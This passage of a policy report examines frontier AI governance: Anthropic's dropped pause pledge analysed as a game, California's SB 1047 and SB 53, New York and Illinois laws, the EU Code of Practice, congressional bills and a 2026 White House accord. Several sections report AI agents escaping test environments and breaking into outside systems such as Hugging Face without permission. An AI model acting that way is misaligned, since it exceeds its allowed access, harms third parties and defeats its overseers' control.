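A promise to match the other company works better. If Alder will pause only when Birch does, and Birch believes this, then Birch gets 4 by pausing and 2 by proceeding, so it should pause. Anthropic's promise to delay when all its competitors are careful follows this logic, but such a promise is much harder to carry out among half a dozen companies that can't see one another's unreleased models.

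Although Anthropic describes a collective action problem, Karnofsky says that today's situation doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies a little behind the leaders would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". In the game, Birch might value an open race at 4.5 instead of 2 because racing is the only way to catch up. Alder's promise to match would then give Birch no reason to pause, since Birch would value the race more than a joint pause, which is worth 4. The legal penalty would still work, because Alder would pause regardless and Birch would get only 2 for proceeding alone.

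The game also leaves out governments' reactions. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Suppose Birch proceeds, but Alder's pause has a probability p of persuading the government to halt both companies, which would be worth 4 to each. Pausing is worth 1 + 3p to Alder on average, and proceeding is worth 2, so Alder should pause if p is greater than 1/3.

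Karnofsky thinks the chance is currently low. He expects a pause without strong evidence of danger would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and hire staff. He also argues that a call for everyone to stop is more persuasive when it comes from the company in the lead, just as a chess player can credibly offer a draw only from the better position. He accepts that a pause could be right in the future, but doesn't believe anyone can specify the circumstances in advance. Nobody has good evidence about this chance, since no leading developer has tried a long pause.

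The scores also make a pause look all-or-nothing. Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra that August was modest, and the Hugging Face break-in gave the company other reasons for it. Still, a short pause may hurt a company far less than a fall from 4 to 1 suggests. The game also counts only the two companies' interests, although most of the people a dangerous model could harm work for neither.

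### Did Anthropic break its word?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise to pause and done so, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they think was the best choice. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they thought less had been lost than it seemed.

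But they also think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic discloses a serious danger in a Risk Report, that won't attract the attention that breaking a pause commitment would have. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the added openness. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest firm promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

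Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he liked the emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without a fixed threshold the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that would alarm people.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is much harsher, although he agrees that an honest announcement was better than a quiet breach later. He argues that people had relied on the pause commitment when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that the company owes them more than an explanation of why the promise was unwise. He suggests that Anthropic should now say "intending" where it says "committed".

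His best evidence is what Anthropic's employees used to say. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear and quoted the sentence Anthropic had printed in bold. Hubinger now says he was describing where the thresholds were, not promising that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new version but concedes that much of the original text, and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more rigid than they were. He says this showed "pretty poor judgement".

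Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he says the company always reserved the right to revise the policy and that people should judge a revision on its merits. He argues that if every loosened rule counts as a betrayal, companies will be afraid to write ambitious rules or correct bad ones. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. In terms of the game, Karnofsky is asking people to reduce the penalty for breaking the promise.

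The text of the exceptions supports Anthropic, since the company had said from the start that it might loosen its rules, but the timing counts against it. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could read early discussions of something similar the month before. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic was still telling the public that it had committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it. The reports and goals that replaced it are useful but don't require the company to stop. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

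### Anthropic's own case for law

Mowshowitz recounts that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, asked Anthropic's staff whether they had used these commitments to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas answered that the aim had been the opposite, to make it easier for legislators to require if-then commitments by having companies first show that they worked.

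That plan partly succeeded. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks, and Anthropic complies through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. But as Karnofsky acknowledges, no legislature has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. He has found that policymakers care strongly about whether a measure is practical and would not slow the industry, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do. On that reasoning, a company that stops promising to pause makes it harder for legislators to demand a pause.

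Anthropic's explanation is nevertheless an argument for regulation. If careful companies can't reasonably stop while careless ones continue, only a rule that covers all of them will help, like the penalty that applies to both Alder and Birch. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Karnofsky agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies".

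Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation than it seems to have done so far. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, several readers went further, objecting that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as beyond its control when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the people best placed to change it. One wanted him to tell the public plainly that a pause is possible and desirable.

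A defender of the policy replied in the same discussion that version 3.0 is itself advocacy, because it shows governments the risks, what the whole industry would need to do, and what outside review could look like. Anthropic's Roadmap also sets a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that become stricter as the risk grows. These steps should help legislators who already want to act, but they put much less pressure on reluctant ones than a leading company would by saying, before every major release, that it would accept a law requiring it and its rivals to stop.

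## From voluntary framework to legal duty: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Anthropic's staff said they had hoped voluntary frameworks would make it easier for legislators to write binding rules. California's legislators tried to write such rules in 2024 with State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required something very like a safety framework. Supporters and opponents both cited promises AI companies had already made.

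### SB 1047 and the promises behind it

The bill applied to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. According to an analysis of the June 2024 version by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol" before training began. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The developer also had to test the model before release and hold it back if the risk was still unreasonable. From 2028, the developer would need a certificate from an outside auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division, a new state body. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation, or about $10 million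 for the cheapest model the bill covered.

Companies' frameworks already contained many of these steps, and the committee noted that developers "already claim to implement" similar risk assessments. But a state official or a judge could apply the "reasonable assurance" standard, so a developer couldn't have met it just by writing a weak protocol and following it.

At a hearing on June 18, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener said that the large labs all claimed to be running such tests or planning to, and that companies had signed a pledge to that effect in Seoul a few weeks earlier. He didn't question their sincerity, but he worried that nobody knew who would be running the companies in five years or how strong the pressure for profit would be by then. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's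 sponsors, added that relying on voluntary commitments alone would punish responsible companies, because they would fall behind in a race. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2026 for dropping its promise to pause.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed the bill in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She objected that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that the bill would hold companies to guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that standards did exist, citing the Seoul commitments and a federal draft on testing. He wrote that the core of the bill was to make the largest labs perform the evaluations "that they have repeatedly committed to perform".

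The promises supported part of Wiener's case, since a company that has told the White House it will test its models can't easily call a duty to test them impossible. But they were a poor answer to Lofgren, because Wiener cited them as proof that standards existed when the companies had only promised to write them. In Seoul the companies had promised to set their thresholds by February 2025, and as of August 2024 most had published none.

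### The same promises as a reason to wait

Business groups used the White House commitments against the bill. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that many of its members had signed the commitments because they favoured a national approach. After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and cited its members' support for the same commitments as evidence that they wanted safe AI. It said it would support "something similar" in California, through an executive order or a bill the following year. Both letters gave far more space to other complaints, especially that a developer could be liable for harm done with a version of its model that someone else had modified.

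OpenAI also opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts that it said made a state law unnecessary, and claimed to have "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, "that included a series of voluntary commitments". Companies don't sign executive orders, and the commitments came three months before this one. OpenAI had conflated commitments it was free to drop with an order that placed legal duties on developers. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*, Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". His reply was close to fair, since OpenAI argued mostly about which level of government should act.

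These letters are direct evidence that companies and their allies used voluntary commitments to argue against a particular bill. They cited the White House commitments rather than their own safety frameworks, and they said they wanted federal rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that SB 1047 would "duplicate the federal efforts", but there was little binding federal law to duplicate. Federal action at the time consisted largely of the White House commitments, nonbinding draft guidance, and an executive order that President Trump revoked five months later.

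Anthropic used its framework to try to reshape the bill. In a July letter to the legislature, Anthropic (2024) compared the required protocols to its own policy and to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. It had applied its policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable. It also reported that the first launch had "uncovered many ambiguities", even though its leaders had spent months drafting the policy. Anthropic concluded that the state should make companies publish a protocol but should not "prescribe or enforce what is in it". It said a company should share the liability if its poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

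Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's amendments and removed the Frontier Model Division. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It wrote that under voluntary frameworks, nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results, and outsiders had no way to check. Anthropic also warned that if the law required only openness, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives as well, such as greater liability.

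Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, so it could miss equally dangerous smaller models while imposing strict rules on harmless uses of large ones. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing guidance. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

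Newsom did not mention company frameworks or voluntary commitments, and the closest he came was his reference to federal guidance. Opponents had tried to use the frameworks and commitments to forestall regulation, but there is no good evidence that this part of their argument persuaded him. Wiener nevertheless addressed voluntary commitments in his office's response to the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying that they "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

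### SB 53: write it, publish it, follow it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to propose a better approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described the group's principles as "trust but verify". According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group put public disclosure first, including disclosure of security practices and pre-release tests, and also stressed third-party risk assessments. Anthropic had welcomed the draft and said it was already doing many of the things the group recommended under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

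Wiener built Senate Bill 53 on this report. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener explained that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all the leading companies would compete on equal terms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined both bills, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and, after publishing them, "will have to follow them". The state would no longer judge whether a protocol gave reasonable assurance of safety. Anthropic had proposed a similar approach in July 2024, but with added liability meant to make companies write good protocols.

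In a finding in the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators also observed that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. They treated the voluntary frameworks as evidence that the duty was practical, and the uneven reporting as evidence that it was needed.

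A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards after assessing a model, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models used only by its own staff. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases each new model. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a problem in California. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

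Legislators made the bill much milder before they passed it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

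They had also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that category doesn't seem to cover the attack. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under that category, but lawyers could dispute much of the definition.

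Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. One of his main objections to SB 1047 was that it identified frontier models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 still does this, although a state department must now review the definition every year. The lighter duties probably did more than the definition to change his mind.

### New York and Illinois

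In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) and the text of the law for California, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) for Illinois.

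| Law | Start date | What large developers must do | Penalties and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
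| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require the audits that California dropped. New York gives companies three days to report an incident, while California usually gives them fifteen. Anthropic lobbied against a 72-hour deadline in 2024, arguing that it would distract the people dealing with the incident.

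The legislators who wrote the three laws don't think the laws are enough. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, they have since asked the leading labs to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, which third parties would verify. They want this agreement in addition to legislation, because companies can act while governments are still catching up. Wiener had spent two years arguing that voluntary commitments need a law behind them, but he was now seeking another voluntary commitment because legislation was too slow.

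### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning severe, large-scale harms. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice. Like SB 53, the Code's safety and security chapter requires the company to write a framework and act on it. But as Stelling and colleagues explain, the EU framework must meet specified criteria for managing risk, and the company has to submit it to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. A Californian framework only has to describe the company's approach, and no official has to approve the description.

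The Act also allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Companies can refuse to sign the Code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. It had published its own safety framework five months earlier, so it was evidently willing to write one, but not on the Code's terms. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

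After announcing that it would sign the Code, OpenAI told California in August 2025 that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" and urged the state not to duplicate them (OpenAI, 2025). A year earlier, it had pointed to the federal government instead. The new argument was better because the Code is backed by a statute, and a company that complies with it has done most of the work that SB 53 requires. However, Californians can't enforce a European code. Legislators partly accommodated OpenAI by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, if any are adopted.

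### Anthropic's second framework

The obvious weakness of SB 53 is that a company writes the rules it must follow. This mattered even before the law took effect. Anthropic could have declared its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to be its framework under SB 53, but in December 2025 it published a separate document for the purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic said the new framework would meet its legal duties, while the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. There is a reasonable case for the split. If every sentence of a safety policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and a company would hesitate to experiment with promises it might have to revise. Anthropic had told legislators in 2024 that such policies were still "wet clay".

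Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that this leaves Anthropic with a detailed policy that has no legal force and a vague one that is legally binding. She reports that the compliance framework sorts models into risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A model could therefore move up a tier without Anthropic having to do anything specific. The voluntary policy still ties ASL-3 safeguards to its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

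The binding document covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from its main, voluntary safety policy in February 2026. The company is therefore legally required to follow its stated approach to cyberattack risks, even though the voluntary policy sets no threshold for them.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, the pause commitment was only in its separate voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote at the time that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve and competition grows. Two months later it openly abandoned the pause commitment, though SB 53 requires a published justification only for changes to the framework a company uses to comply. The law also does very little to stop a company from dropping a commitment openly. Even if the pause commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have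 removed it as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

However, the law does apply to the voluntary policy to some extent. SB 53 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in its official framework or elsewhere. If Anthropic claimed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to have safeguards that it didn't have, it could be breaking the law. Honestly withdrawing a promise about the future would not by itself violate this ban.

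Other companies have good reason to copy Anthropic, because a thinner legal framework contains fewer commitments that critics can accuse them of breaking. The legislators who wrote the laws had hoped for more detailed frameworks. The Midas Project's case against OpenAI under SB 53 rested on one table entry in the detailed Preparedness Framework, and three months later OpenAI published its own separate compliance document.

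### Should the law set a minimum?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe what goes into a framework. Gallagher reports Ball's view that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead the way.

The history of the frameworks gives Ball some support. If California had copied OpenAI's first framework into a statute in 2023, companies would have had to keep running a kind of test that OpenAI later judged flawed until the legislature changed the rule. xAI's limit on lying was precise but may have been a poor measure of the danger. Prescriptive rules also tend to suit existing companies, since those are the ones legislators consult.

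Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she objects to companies writing them too. She also doubts that audits alone would help, because an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had. The audits in Illinois will have the same problem if auditors can only compare a company's conduct with its own framework.

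Gallagher wants a body that is neither a legislature nor a company to set the minimum. In American accounting, an independent nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. For AI, she points to "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that nobody has yet put into practice. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private bodies, which would compete to develop ways of achieving them. AI companies would presumably prefer the most lenient of these bodies, so the government would need enough expertise to notice when one was too lenient.

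The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because many useful minimum standards wouldn't be technical. A law could require a senior executive in charge of risk and an internal audit, both missing from most companies' frameworks, and neither requirement would go out of date with the next model. A law could also require each company to state which safeguard it will apply at each of its thresholds, while leaving the choice to the company. That would close the gap Gallagher found in Anthropic's compliance framework without requiring legislators to understand classifiers. It would also limit how far a company could weaken its framework by rewriting it, since the required contents would have to stay.

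Europe's Code offers some evidence that this is practical. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and has placeholders for some sections. A company can evidently work from common requirements and still fill in much of the detail itself. Ball's argument is much stronger against fixed test scores and particular safeguards than against rules about who is responsible and what a framework must contain.

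### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before them, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Companies would therefore no longer have the final say on releasing their own models, though the proposals differ in how much they would leave to company frameworks.

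Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably leave the most to companies' own rules and the state laws that enforce them. Those rules and laws would still have to supply much of the detail, with the power to block a model as a backstop.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer might well submit its framework to support its application, but a regulator would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. This requirement would have changed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI decided what its own wording meant and launched the model the same day.

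None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has argued that Congress should displace those laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and only on the matters that regime covers. The White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, relies least on what companies write about themselves. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Such liability is a version of the stronger incentive that Anthropic asked for in 2024 and that California left out of SB 53. Most of the draft's measures would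 take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, companies would work mainly under their own frameworks until mid-2028.

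## The 2026 White House pact and proposals for outside checks

President Trump has opposed federal legislation on AI safety. In September 2026 he asked the leading companies to sign a list of promises, as the Biden administration had done in 2023. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Unlike the 2023 text, it requires each company to bring in an independent auditor. But the company chooses the auditor, and several critics doubt that this is a real check.

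### From early access to a pact

The administration had spent much of the year on the narrower goal of giving government testers access to new models before public release. According to EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed voluntary early-access agreements with several leading developers on May 5. The White House also drafted an executive order on AI, then shelved it because officials and companies feared it would slow innovation.

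The draft was already mild. It was voluntary, focused on the government's own defences, and ruled out any future licensing system, as an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out. The article concluded that this administration treated voluntary measures as the upper limit of AI policy rather than the minimum. It also warned that without an order, officials would keep getting access through back channels, an arrangement that Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless".

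Trump signed a revised order in early June. It lets certain developers give the government brief, limited access to a model before release so officials can test it for threats to national security and cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, though with criticisms.

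BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* points out that the order sets up neither comprehensive regulation nor independent self-regulation, and gives companies that cooperate no legal safe harbour. BBB National Programs is a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in the subject, but its objection is useful. If a government tester finds that a model is alarmingly good at hacking, there is no agreed rule for what the developer should do next.

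By late June some executives wanted firmer rules. The government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this improvised oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Their industry had donated heavily to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone. Companies evidently don't always prefer to have no rules, especially when officials can intervene without them.

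The White House met companies in August to settle the details of the June order. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers would give the government access to models at least 30 days before release. This would be voluntary and would reportedly apply only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said he hoped for "a clear, credible, national framework" with defined criteria and timelines. The administration finished the framework that month but didn't publish it. Nobody outside the talks can therefore check which models it covers or whether a company that gives ten days' notice has violated it, which makes the framework almost useless as evidence that companies keep their promises.

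Meanwhile, more models were getting out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The White House meeting came after these incidents and after several AI executives, most insistently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had called for slower development at the frontier.

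### What the six companies signed

The document has two names because Trump posted it on Truth Social as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. It is one page long, plus a page of signatures. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments and have safety frameworks, did not sign it.

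Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. Each company agrees to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
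2. an internal team with the power to check that these controls are working as intended and to see that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board, which hears from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would take the steps whether or not a law required them.

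The second layer fills a gap that SaferAI found in most companies' frameworks. The promise of an outside auditor is also firmer than anything in the Seoul commitments.

The accord contains no capability thresholds and no promise to delay a dangerous model, so in those respects it commits the signers to less than their own frameworks do. It sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that it also names no auditors.

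A bigger problem is the phrase "as intended". Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, has signed the accord and designs a filter to stop 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor sends 2,000 such requests, and the filter stops 1,900. The control is working as intended, so the auditor approves it, even though 100 dangerous requests got through and an expert might think that far too many. If the filter had stopped only 1,400, the auditor would have reported a fault and the board committee would have had to make sure it was fixed. Heron could have stayed on sale in the meantime, and nobody would have had to tell the public.

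### The president's case for self-policing

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from developers. Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. If people used AI for harm, he said, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it.

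The point about complexity has some merit. A company's engineers know its models far better than any official does, and a legislature that misunderstands the technology may require the wrong test. But the signers promised to let independent assessors examine their controls, so they presumably think outsiders can do it. British and American government testers had also examined several models before release, including GPT-5.3-Codex.

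The FBI and the CIA are poorly suited to handle the kind of incidents that led to the meeting. Those agencies pursue people who misuse a tool, whereas at Hugging Face the developer's own agents did the damage during a test. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive their customers. The commission is probably the federal body best placed to give the accord some legal weight. If a signer falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a similar theory.

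In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump also compared the document to "a constitution" and presented it as proof that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself. Like the Seoul signatures, the pact could not prove this on the day it was signed. The comparison to a constitution is also loose, since a constitution usually comes with a court to settle what it means.

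That afternoon, The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger but lacked the authority to make anyone act. The second and fourth layers are a sensible response, but they would help only if the internal team could go to directors willing to overrule management. That may be difficult at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board.

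Participants disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord "a start". The 2023 commitments had at least pointed towards binding obligations, whereas the 2026 text accepts only that a law may make sense some day.

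This doesn't show that the accord prevented a law. Trump opposed legislation before the accord, and Congress was already deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that new technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was elusive. The accord gave opponents of a law something else to cite, but three serious bills were still before Congress two months later.

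### Praise, conditions and objections

The most favourable think-tank review came from the Cato Institute, which is libertarian and generally sceptical of regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" because it charts a path towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI, but added that it leaves other questions about how to govern these systems unanswered. On this view, an incomplete standard that companies can revise is still worth having because a bad statute is hard to repeal.

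The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can succeed only if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs up the voluntary promises. The government could do this without a licensing agency, for example by refusing to buy models from any company that couldn't show a recent independent audit. Companies would keep control of their own procedures but would lose money if they neglected them.

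Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, is more critical. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), he objects that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire an auditor to examine one product for two weeks, or every model for a year, and call either an independent assessment. The Heron example has the same weakness, since the developer chose the 95% figure.

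Accounting shows the risk of letting companies hire and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years while earning large fees from the company. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors. Nobody inspects AI auditors, and the accord doesn't define what makes one independent.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the voluntary approach. Duball reports that he told NPR the only way to reduce the risks is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". He argues that AI developers make unsafe decisions and other people bear the consequences.

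To illustrate his point about liability, suppose a safeguard costs $60 million and would remove a 2% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million (2% of $5 billion), so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company that won't have to pay for the damage saves $60 million by not buying it. If the company is liable for all the damage, buying the safeguard leaves it $40 million better off on average. Liability therefore gives the company a financial reason to buy the safeguard without anyone having to write a technical standard or inspect a laboratory.

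Liability works less well for the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address. No company could pay for an epidemic that killed millions, so the most it could lose in a lawsuit would be less than the harm, and a court would act only after people had died. Liability is much better suited to accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. A nonprofit and a law firm have already brought a class action against OpenAI over that attack, under a California computer-fraud law. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied. The companies' liability is already a concern for investors, but it is still too uncertain for engineers to use in deciding how much to spend on safety.

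### A FINRA for AI

Some of the companies had been considering a stronger check than the accord. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. He also asked the leaders of the G7 countries for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. A Brookings article called that proposal "obviously self-serving" but wise, because Hassabis had conceded that companies need governments to achieve their aims. The article recommended that the G7 accept the offer and make the standards enforceable.

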